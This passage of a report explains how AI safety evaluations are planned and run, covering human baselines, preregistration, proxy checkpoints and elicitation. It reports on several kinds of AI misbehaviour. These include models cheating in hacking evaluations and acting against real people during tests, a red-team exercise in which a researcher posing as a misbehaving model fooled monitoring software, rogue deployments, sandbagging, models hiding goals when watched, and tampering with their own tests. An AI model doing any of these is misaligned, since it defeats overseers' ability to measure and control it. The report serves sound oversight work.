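Leaving out failed attempts shortens the times further. METR got 286 usable times from about 460 attempts at its HCAST tasks, and success rates on the longer tasks were often below 50%. Most people also stopped within eight hours. The HCAST contributor points out that a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours would then get about the same baseline as one that takes them 1 to 100 hours. Kwa and colleagues accept that the recorded times may understate the difficulty of their longest tasks, which would make models look less capable than they are. But they argue that many of the failures are weak evidence of difficulty, since some people lacked the expertise and others gave up to move on to tasks that paid better.

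Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had the same problem with pay. They had expected a fee per answer plus a bonus for correct answers to work well, but people who found a question too hard typed a short wrong answer and moved on. Working with people the institute already knew helped. Before using a payment scheme in a large experiment, staff now ask colleagues how they would cheat it.

The choice of people to measure can matter more than any of this. METR compared outside contractors with the maintainers of its own software on a handful of real problems, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A contractor may be a fair stand-in for a hacker who has never seen the target system, but a maintainer is the better comparison for judging whether a model could replace a developer's own research staff. The AI Security Institute agrees on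 the comparison group with the officials who will use the results, asking them in advance whether they would be worried if a model beat that group.

Human baselines are scarce for long tasks. METR's current collection has 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, but only five have measured times, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The rest rely on estimates, which can be strange. In METR's data, the easy version of the HCAST contributor's task was listed at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor still found that leaving out all the estimated tasks barely changed METR's overall trend, perhaps because models at the time failed most of those tasks.

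The gap matters more for stronger models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the central estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

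More money would help only up to a point. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, which is less than the going price of one website replica. But Lee notes that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to make the time. Hiring more people wouldn't shorten an attempt either, because splitting the task among them would change what it measures. Each attempt therefore takes four weeks of full-time work, as long as the whole 20-day testing period in the EU Code, so an evaluator who wants such a baseline has to start before the model arrives.

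Another reason to start early is that skilled people may grow unwilling to work without AI, which would make baselines of unaided performance harder to collect and existing ones difficult to replace. In METR's follow-up study of how much AI speeds up programmers, some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster.

### Finding the faulty tasks

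Having people attempt the tasks also exposes mistakes in the tasks themselves. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a test of professional work such as consulting, investment banking and corporate law, which 256 experts helped to build. For 96 tasks, a fifth of the total, experts who had neither written nor reviewed a task did it from scratch. They found a minor problem in the prompt, marking guide or accompanying data in 10 percent of these tasks, and the team applied the corrections to the rest of the test. The task writers had also overestimated how long the work would take, expecting an average of 1.70 hours when the experts needed 1.37.

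A trial run on existing models is cheaper than one with people, but it is much less useful for telling an impossible task from a very hard one. Builders of training environments can avoid this problem by keeping only tasks that a model solves at least once in, say, 64 or 128 attempts. Safety evaluators can't use this filter because they need some tasks that no current model can do in order to measure better models. For those tasks, the best evidence that a score of zero reflects the model's limits is that a person has solved the task from the instructions alone.

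Some errors in a test lower a model's score only when the model is good enough to reach the right answer, as the CORE-Bench team found with Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose the grading rejects correct answers on a share f of the tasks, and these tasks are no harder than the others. A model that can solve a share p of all tasks will then score p × (1 − f). Lee reports that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, an older exam on general knowledge, contain errors. If all these errors led to correct answers being rejected, a model able to answer 20 percent of the questions would score 18.7 percent, and hardly anyone would notice. A model able to answer 95 percent would score 88.8 percent and wrongly miss a threshold of 90.

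Even METR, which has had people solve all of its tasks, sometimes has to repair one while testing a new model. The time this takes depends on what was wrong. If the fault is in the scoring program, the evaluator can rescore the saved work of both people and models. If the instructions were wrong, the human times may no longer apply, and a person has to do the task again.

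## Fixing the protocol and the meaning of results in advance

Even with working tests and good human baselines, an evaluator may not know what a score of 45 percent would mean on the day a model arrives. Preregistration means fixing in writing, before testing starts, the methods, the scoring and how possible results will be interpreted. Social scientists call such a document a pre-analysis plan. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, researchers write it before they analyse their data and generally register it on a third party's website.

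### What a plan adds to tests and thresholds

After evaluators have written a hacking task and its scoring program, they still have to decide how many attempts the model gets and what happens if it refuses. On one biology test, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which put GPT-6 Astra above the threshold. When a choice can change the result like this, readers need to know whether the evaluator made it before or after seeing the score.

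A developer's published capability threshold usually describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, but not the test scores that would show a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum calls working out those scores one of the most challenging parts of an assessment. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute hoped eventually to link each threshold to a set of tests and define in advance which results would exceed it.

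*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under this standard, developers should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one example, a score below 60 percent, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score therefore leads to more testing.

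A decision can also depend on several tests together. In another of their examples, a developer raises a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the experts' average on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

An exact threshold, fixed in advance, can still rest on a false assumption. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failing a stand-in task is good evidence of safety only if a model must be able to do that task before it can do the dangerous one. Evaluators can at least write this assumption next to the threshold, so that reviewers can challenge it before the model arrives.

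### The UK institute's procedure

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute used the word "preregistration" for its practice of approving the experiments and a draft report before staff connect a new model. The plan has four parts. The background covers the risk model and earlier research. The methodology describes the tasks, baselines, and scoring, and how staff will analyse and present the results. The elicitation part gives guidelines for adjusting prompts and tools and for getting around safeguards once staff have access. The last part sets out the form of the results, including the headline statements the team expects to make. Drafting these statements before there are any results can reveal that an experiment could never support what the team wants to say.

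AISI staff still choose the final prompts and settings once they have access to the model, but in 2025 the institute standardised how they do it. The checklist in its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes establishing a baseline, picking a type of analysis and running a pilot study. Researchers also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The institute still endorsed preregistration in 2026. That July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It calls preregistration "best practice" and describes it in almost the same words as the institute used in 2024. The institute presented the guidance on its website in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI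 measurement*. However, an endorsement doesn't show how often staff finish a plan before a short testing window opens. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, where a late change of criteria could do the most harm.

In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that some developers may sometimes choose to preregister. An academic study, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), went further by locking the prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts before collecting any data. The study's software checks the locked file's digital fingerprint at every update, so nobody can edit the file unnoticed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes questions about which decision rules the evaluators set in advance and which deviations they allowed.

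### Saving time during the test

The AI Security Institute gives three reasons for preregistering, all to do with running the project: to agree on what the report will look like, to reduce work and uncertainty during testing, and to give research directors and outside advisers enough time to check the work.

Someone has to choose the experiments, decide how to score and present them, and get approval. None of this requires the new model, and if the team waits until the model arrives, the experiments start later. Doing this work in advance shortens the assessment, as long as the decisions still make sense once the model is available.

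That last condition is the weakest part of the argument, and some work remains even when it holds. In 2024, the institute aimed to run its quickest automated tests within a few days but allowed one to two weeks for the whole process, including quality checks and reporting. It was already preregistering by then, so much of the extra time is probably for work that a plan can't remove, such as checking the results.

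Safety teams also need time to consider their results before launch. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how long their teams had, and give full marks only if they give a rough figure. In their model answer, the team had two weeks to discuss the results and recommend what to do, and the launch came ten days later. They regard a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management. A team that has agreed its decision rules in advance doesn't have to argue about what counts as a high score, but it still has to read any strange answers.

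### Keeping the criteria still

Preregistration also keeps evaluators from picking the choices that give the answer they want, because they commit to their choices before seeing any scores. Many reasonable choices affect the score, and evaluators who have seen the scores know which choice leads to which conclusion. They may also prefer one conclusion, because a developer wants to launch and an outside tester wants to be invited back.

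Fixing the protocol and the meaning of results in advance works only if the plan is specific enough to rule out switching to a more convenient method or interpretation later, and if someone outside the team can confirm when it was written. A private draft saves as much time as a registered plan but gives outsiders little protection against later changes. For full marks under STREAM, developers must state whether they registered their interpretation publicly or shared it with a credible third party.

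Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested this kind of protection against p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. They used language models to judge two sets of data where they knew the right answer. One set was peer reviews from 2020, which they presumed people had written. The other was food diaries in which people were no more likely to eat less on the second day than on the first. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a combination as a successful hack if the result was at least three percentage points too high.

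When the researchers used the same combination on the next model released, the false result disappeared in 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diaries. They also registered their plan in March 2026 and waited for the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had worked as hacks on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

This experiment concerned models used as research tools, so its percentages may not apply to safety tests. But nobody can tune a test to a model they have never used, which gives outside evaluators an advantage if they register a plan before getting access. A developer's own staff may have been testing earlier checkpoints for months, so a plan they write just before the final tests offers less protection against tuning.

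The finding also suggests that fixing too much in advance is risky. If settings tuned on one model often stop working on the next, frozen prompts could make a new model look weaker than it is. The UK institute therefore has good reason not to fix the final prompts in advance, though this also allows manipulation.

The International Network's guidance deals with part of this problem by dividing the test questions. As a starting point, evaluators explore with two to five questions, adjust their prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the set, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. They don't look at the final questions until they finish adjusting. This prevents them from inflating the score by tuning to those questions, but they could still get a low score by giving up early. A plan should therefore also state how much effort they will put into elicitation.

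### When the plan turns out to be wrong

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that preregistration can prevent bias and selective analysis, but says it may sometimes be undesirable because the field is young and evaluators often discover an experiment's limits only while running it. If the plan turns out to be faulty, a team that follows it could report a misleading score, but may look as if it is changing the criteria if it departs from the plan.

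The UK AISI's experience in 2026 supports the point about late discoveries. In July, it reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. In August, MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported AISI's disclosure that models had acted against real people and organisations during its tests. AISI changed its protocols in response. A commitment made in a plan would be a poor reason to continue such a test.

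Evaluators can still change a preregistered plan, as long as they record the change. If the researchers in the physics study find a flaw, they leave the original file untouched, so readers can see which rules applied to which experiments. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, puts a pilot after registration and allows changes if evaluators document them. Readers still have to judge whether a recorded change was justified.

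Evaluators can also keep confirmatory results, which follow the plan, apart from exploratory ones. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, set some models aside for the final test. If the researchers had to fix the testing software after running one of these models, they could no longer use it for confirmation and had to start again with a fresh model, which they had already named. They later tested two frontier models and reported the results, but left them out of the confirmatory totals.

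Safety evaluators can hold back some tasks so that, after repairing a fault, they can test the model on tasks that played no part in finding it. They can't switch to a fresh model, because the decision concerns one particular model.

Many problems are predictable, so a plan can include rules for them. The template from Thomas and colleagues has researchers decide how to handle unusable answers, for instance by rerunning each one once with the same settings before dropping it. Under the UK institute's 2024 approach, worrying or surprising results in quick automated tests would lead to one or two weeks of more manual work. If that also raised concerns, experts would spend several weeks on deeper testing. An evaluator with only three days of access would have to stop long before the deeper testing, so the plan should also specify what to report if time runs out.

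These replies work well for tests with known tasks and scores. They are less convincing for open-ended exploration or a completely new kind of test, where evaluators may not know what a meaningful result would look like. For such work, registering the question and the time available may be enough.

### A hacking test with its rules written down

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model could break into a small company's network without human help. It has 80 tasks, each with a hidden flag for the model to find. Staff will use 20 tasks for elicitation and 40 for scoring, and keep 20 in reserve. Before they receive the model, they send the following rules to another country's institute.

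| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Five per task, and one success is enough |
| Elicitation budget | Two engineers work for two days on the 20 elicitation tasks |
| Computing limit | 20 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt |
| Threshold | 20 or more of the 40 tasks solved puts the model over the threshold; 14 or fewer rules the capability out |
| Inconclusive result | With 15 to 19 solved, run the 20 reserve tasks once; of all 60, 30 or more is over the threshold, 23 or fewer rules the capability out, and anything between is "not ruled out" |
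| Broken task | Repair it within two hours and rerun all five attempts, or count it as solved |

The computing limit belongs in the plan because AISI found in 2026 that raising such limits changes the capability evaluators measure. The gap between 14 and 20 allows for chance. If the tasks are independent, a model that solves half of such tasks on average has about a 4 percent chance of solving 14 or fewer out of 40. The reserve tasks give it a second chance to be wrongly cleared, which raises the total risk to about 6 percent. The rules allow only one extension because the risk would be higher still if staff could keep adding tasks until they liked the result.

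In the clean case, the model solves 9 of the 40 tasks. Staff read its attempts and find no broken tasks and no sign that it was holding back. Nine is well below 14, so they add the figures to the draft report and rule out the capability at this level of effort.

In the ambiguous case, the model solves 13 tasks, but staff find that the target computer never started in two of the others. An engineer repairs one of these within an hour, and the model solves it on the rerun, which makes 14. Nobody can repair the other in time, so it counts as solved and the total is 15. Staff then run the reserve tasks, and the model solves 10 of them. With 25 of the 60 tasks counted as solved, the institute reports that it couldn't rule out the capability.

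Without the rules, staff might have dropped both broken tasks and reported 13 out of 38, or 34 percent. That is just below the threshold of 35 percent (14 out of 40), so they would have cleared the model. Dropping broken tasks is normal and defensible, so this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith.

Staff also notice that many failed attempts ended at the computing limit, which the plan didn't anticipate. They double the limit on five of the unsolved tasks, and the model solves two of them. They report this as an exploratory result and leave the official count at 25, but the developer now has another reason to treat the model as dangerous.

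## Using earlier models and checkpoints in place of the final one

Evaluators whose tests and plan are ready can start before the final model arrives if they have a proxy model, which is an earlier or similar model to test in its place. They use proxy models in three ways, and each depends on something staying the same.

| Use | What the evaluator gains | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
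| Rehearsing on a public model | Working software, tasks and graders | The form of access, and roughly how the model behaves during a test |
| Testing an early checkpoint | A provisional result for the model under review | The model's abilities and tendencies through the rest of its training |
| Carrying a finding over from an older model | A reason to skip or shorten some tests | Everything the finding relied on, including the safeguards and the likely routes to harm |

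If the assumption behind a rehearsal fails, the software usually breaks, and staff lose some time repairing it. The other two uses can fail unnoticed, because the evaluator still has a valid result, but for a different model.

### Similar enough

In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that it was considering doing most of its testing on proxy models that were available earlier and "sufficiently similar" to the model a company would deploy. It would then need the final version only to check that the two were similar enough. The institute said that how to define similarity precisely, how to structure such tests and how to validate their results were open scientific questions.

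There may be no single definition of similarity between an earlier checkpoint and the final model, because it depends on what the evaluation measures. A few days of extra training could teach a model to refuse dangerous requests while leaving its knowledge of biology almost unchanged. A checkpoint from before that training would then be a good proxy for the final model on a biology exam but a bad one on a test of safeguards.

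### What changes before release

A well-known dispute over checkpoints concerns OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Under *Scope of testing*, its system card lists a near-final checkpoint and the release version. OpenAI described the changes after the near-final checkpoint as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, on the same base model, and judged that its earlier test results still applied. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that the card's tests were mostly not run on the released model. He also thought many of the scores were too low to trust even for a weaker checkpoint.

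Outside testers still often receive unfinished versions. UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, according to miclchen. In April 2026, SecureBio received two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Three experts spent about 22 hours in total talking to both, but SecureBio ran its question sets only on the newer one, so those results can't show how much the model changed between the two. Running one short set on both would have given at least a rough measure.

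The checkpoints also lacked the public product's filters for dangerous biology requests, which OpenAI had switched off. The newer checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4 did, but GPT-5.4 was tested with its filters on. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests after launch, though it was more confident in its assessment of the model's knowledge.

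OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing the final checkpoint requires no assumptions about later training, but it can't begin until training has finished.

### "Similarly safe" models in the EU Code

The EU AI Office's Code of Practice has rules for applying a finding about one model to another. A company compares its new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and the Code assumes it does if the model is its own. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

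The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of both general ability and the specific risk. The company may disregard negligible measurement error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

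A company that meets these conditions doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker imagines Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, its large, medium and small models, at the same time. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

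The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but doesn't specify how wide. Suppose the reference model scores 60 percent on a benchmark and the new one scores 59, each with an error of 3 points either way. The error on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A company that only checks whether the new model scored lower has therefore left no margin, because the new model could be about 3 points better.

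A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if someone discovers a danger that the original assessment missed. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

These rules are little help with a model that clearly outperforms all its predecessors, because it doesn't meet the benchmark condition. They mainly let evaluators skip smaller models in the same family, which could leave more time to test the more capable one.

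Anthropic's February 2026 risk report uses similar reasoning. According to a review by METR (2026), the report makes a single argument about automated research that covers Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". The argument therefore can't cover a more capable model such as Claude Mythos Preview.

### Cheap signals during training

Developers can tell early whether a model is likely to need the full set of tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they first screen planned training runs, for example by how much computing power each will use. Small runs can skip the detailed assessment unless the model is specialised in a risky area, such as biological sequences.

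During a larger training run, some developers track "leading indicators" and compare them with the pattern from earlier generations. These are measurements that are easy to run, such as benchmark scores or perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model is improving about as expected, it can go through a streamlined assessment of mostly automated benchmarks, which takes days. A large jump calls for an immediate investigation and possibly tighter security for the rest of training. Tests of whether the model could remove a particular obstacle to causing harm can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. An unexpectedly low score also deserves a closer look, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

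Outside evaluators could use the same signals to decide which experts to book, but only if the developer shares those signals. However, some benchmarks reveal little until the developer has fine-tuned the model, and the Forum says nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain will mean for real-world abilities.

### How far earlier scores predict later ones

A more ambitious approach is to forecast the final model's scores. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to relate AI capabilities to the computing used in training, but concluded that the public data were inadequate for this. Of the 62 models in the sample, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one released in 2026.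 Costa fitted a line to the seven points but did not treat it as a stable law.

New versions of a test add another source of error. Costa compared seven models' time horizons on the old and new versions of METR's test. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206, so an eightfold increase on the old version corresponds to about a twelvefold increase on the new one. The slope's 95 percent confidence interval allows an increase on the new version of anywhere from about 8-fold to 18-fold. Costa estimates that about 31 models would have to be tested on both versions to reliably detect a slope that differs from one by 10 percent.

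Developers are better placed to make forecasts, since they know how much compute they used and can test as many checkpoints as they like. Outsiders can make a cruder forecast by assuming that a new model will score the same as its predecessor. A few results show how far off this can be:

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare expert knowledge of biology (SecureBio) | GPT-5.4: 57.2% | GPT-5.5 checkpoint: 53.2% | 4 points too high |
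| Virology questions | GPT-5.5 checkpoint: 52% | GPT-6 Astra: 56% | 4 points too low |
| Reproducing scientific papers (CORE-Bench) | Claude Opus 4.1: 51% | Claude Opus 4.5: 78% | 27 points too low |

These comparisons are rough because GPT-5.4's biology score leaves out the roughly 16 percent of questions it refused, and the CORE-Bench scores come from each model's better scaffold. Three cases are far too few to establish a typical error, but they do suggest that the distance from the threshold matters as much as the size of the error. OpenAI's threshold for the virology questions is 31 percent, so a forecast of 52 percent would have led to the right conclusion about Astra despite being 4 points off. The same error could reverse the conclusion for a model forecast to score 29 percent.

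### Assessing companies on a schedule

Some studies are too slow to fit any release schedule, even with a good proxy for the final model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to periodically assess each AI company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry.

The first Frontier Risk Report covered February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used the models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It studied what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

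To measure ability, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. It judged the agents' motives mostly from real incidents, the incentives that training creates and the companies' own experiments, and gave little weight to behavioural benchmarks. To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, as it can monitor a model's written reasoning.

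METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Nobody could do this work in three days before a launch, and some of it remains useful at launch. For its June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received updated answers to the questionnaire OpenAI had filled in for the pilot. METR lists another exercise from August to October 2026. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running uplift studies periodically, partly because their cost may make it infeasible to repeat them for every model.

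The drawback is that the findings only cover models from an earlier date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of METR's view sixteen weeks after 15 July.

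### Testing while the model is still in training

Besides helping with scheduling, testing earlier models and checkpoints makes sense because a model can cause harm before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that someone could steal an unreleased model, staff could misuse it, or it could pursue goals nobody intended. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

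Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the training process itself. The simplest version needs only checkpoints. Evaluators can either send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on each checkpoint or run their own tests through an online connection. A fixed set can be prepared in advance and reused throughout the run, but it doesn't let evaluators follow up on a strange answer. Apollo notes that tests of the final model "sit on the critical path" and delay the release, while tests of checkpoints can run while training continues.

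Apollo wants early checkpoints both as substitutes for the final model and because it suspects they may reveal something the final model hides. A model that pursues its own goals might show this openly at some point in training, then learn to behave well whenever its developers are watching. If evaluators also can't understand its reasoning, tests of the final version would not detect those goals. Apollo is very uncertain about this but considers it likely enough to justify testing early checkpoints.

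It also recommends that outsiders inspect the training data and the developer's record of what it changed and why. Developers who train away every worrying sign may end up with a model that only looks safe. One major obstacle is that competitors could use large amounts of a model's raw reasoning to copy it. Another is that nobody knows how best to test for this kind of scheming, since nobody has yet seen a model do it outside experiments.

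### When ability jumps

An older model is less informative about a new one the more the two differ. It is therefore least useful when the new model is much more capable, which is when evaluators most need the information. This is a serious objection to relying on proxies in late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

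Evaluators can check how well an earlier checkpoint stands in for the final model by doing the long study on the checkpoint and then running a short test on both. With more questions in the short test, they can detect smaller differences. Suppose the checkpoint answers about half of 100 questions correctly. If chance affects the two runs independently, the final model has to be about 20 percentage points better for evaluators to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 400 questions, about 10 points would be enough. Comparing the two models question by question would usually let evaluators detect even smaller differences.

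The test also has to leave room for a higher score, and evaluators must try to elicit the final model's full capabilities. On CORE-Bench, for example, a confirmatory test in the standard scaffold would have ranked Claude Opus 4.5 below Opus 4.1 and missed its large gain with the Claude Code scaffold. Evaluators therefore need to spend some of the testing window on elicitation, even if they expect the final model to match the proxy.

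When the short test finds a jump, the earlier study no longer supports the release, and there may be no time to repeat it. The developer can postpone the launch. The Frontier Model Forum also describes preparing safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible results and continuing the detailed testing during a limited release. This works only if the range included the jump.

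## Work that can only be done with the model itself

Even if an earlier checkpoint is a good proxy, evaluators have to test the model that will ship. They connect it to their software, adjust prompts and tools to suit it, run the tests, read its answers and check the results. Most of these steps can't start until the previous one is finished, which sets a minimum length for the testing window.

### Published durations

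The AI Security Institute's 2024 approach to testing has three tiers, and worrying results at one tier lead to the next. The tiers differ mainly in how much staff do by hand. Light testing is automated. In standard testing, staff also tune prompts and tools, look for new ways around the safeguards and bring in some experts. Elevated testing involves full expert probing and sometimes an uplift study. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum estimated that developers' own assessments take about as long as these tiers.

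| Work | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Light testing | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting | AI Security Institute |
| Standard testing | One to two weeks | AI Security Institute |
| Elevated testing | Several weeks | AI Security Institute |
| Comparing a model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks | Days | Frontier Model Forum |
| Testing a model near a threshold | A few days to a couple of weeks, longer if early results are worrying | Frontier Model Forum |
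| METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks, with preliminary findings after 10 days | miclchen |
| CAISI's expert probing of Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | One week | Anthropic |

The institute called its tiers an ideal it was still working towards. The last two rows show how long testers spent, which may be less time than they needed.

The tiers save time only if light testing identifies the models that need a closer look. The institute warned that light tests have low accuracy and may understate what a model can do. It also didn't know how often light tests would miss a danger, leading evaluators to skip the weeks of deeper testing that would have found it.

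### Connecting the model

Evaluators can test the connection with an older model, but the new one may work differently. Claude Opus 4.6 came with a mode in which the model adjusts how long it reasons, and with four effort settings. It also no longer let testers write the beginning of an answer for the model to continue, so any test that relied on this would have stopped working.

A developer knows about such changes before launch. If it sent testers the technical description early, or a dummy connection that returns fixed answers, they could make many of the repairs before the model arrived.

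Other faults appear only once the tests are running. Anthropic staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for its own tests, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. This is faster than working by hand, but a misaligned model could tamper with the tests. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, though it noted that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Evaluators could use an older model for the repairs, which would at least keep the model under review from altering its own tests.

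### Elicitation

Once the connection works, evaluators look for the setup that brings out the model's full ability. The AI Security Institute experiments with prompts, scaffolds, and settings such as how random the model's answers are. It also tries to get around refusals and sometimes trains the model further on similar tasks.

Settings tuned on an older model may understate a newer one. Let S(m, x) be the score of model m with setup x, and let x_old be the setup that gave the older model its highest score. If evaluators reuse x_old, they understate the new model by

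max_x S(new, x) − S(new, x_old)

Apart from chance, reusing an old setup can only understate a new model's best performance. On CORE-Bench, for example, the standard scaffold was the better of two for Claude Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.5 scored 36 points lower with it than with Claude Code. The true gap could be larger, since an even better scaffold may exist.

A scaffold built for one model can hold back a stronger one. One likely reason is that engineers design scaffolds around a model's weaknesses. If a model loses track during long tasks, they may divide the work into small steps and stop an attempt early when it goes badly. A stronger model may not need the small steps and may recover from a bad start if allowed to continue.

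The gap between low and high elicitation effort can be large even for a single model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study that compared the two on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33 percent with low effort and 62.2 percent with high effort. The amount of elicitation would therefore have determined whether the model passed a 50 percent threshold.

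When Anthropic instructed Opus 4.6 to use its tools heavily and write its own tests first, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 80.8 to 81.4 percent. But on one of the company's tests of AI research skills, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance. Some of the staff Anthropic surveyed thought that with powerful enough scaffolding, Opus 4.6 would already be close to the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job.

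Evaluators can't just choose the highest effort setting in advance either, because it may not give the best score. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1 percent at low effort and 65.4 percent at maximum effort. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, it scored 59.5 percent at maximum effort and 62.7 percent one setting lower. The second difference is small and may be partly chance, but evaluators would have to try both settings to find out.

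Evaluators who only want to know which of two models is stronger may need less elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites Ndzomga (2026), who tested 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that model rankings stayed stable when scores shifted. This supports quick comparisons with an older model, although CORE-Bench shows exceptions. It helps less with thresholds, which usually depend on the score itself.

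Progress on elicitation depends on how many rounds of trial and error fit into the window. Suppose staff run the practice tasks overnight and spend the next day reading the failures and changing the setup. In a three-day window, they can run the practice tasks on the first night and the final test on the second, leaving the third day for reading and reporting. This schedule lets them adjust the setup only once, so it helps to prepare several candidate setups beforehand and run them all on the first night, if the rate limit allows.

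The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the elicitation effort to what a plausible attacker could do with the resources available. If the model is a modest improvement over an earlier one, evaluators may be able to estimate how much elicitation will add by looking at how much it added last time, but a larger improvement requires more experiments. The Forum also recommends working with the developer's post-training team, which has usually spent weeks learning what the model responds to.

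The institute asks for a version of the model without refusal training and for the ability to train it further. An evaluator with only the public version may spend much of the testing period getting around refusals, and a low score may reflect the safeguards more than the model's capabilities.

No amount of elicitation proves that a model can't do better. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's result is a lower bound, which an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its own scores as a conservative lower bound on what extra computing can achieve, because its experiments used only one type of scaffold, though they gave models larger token budgets and let them resubmit answers.

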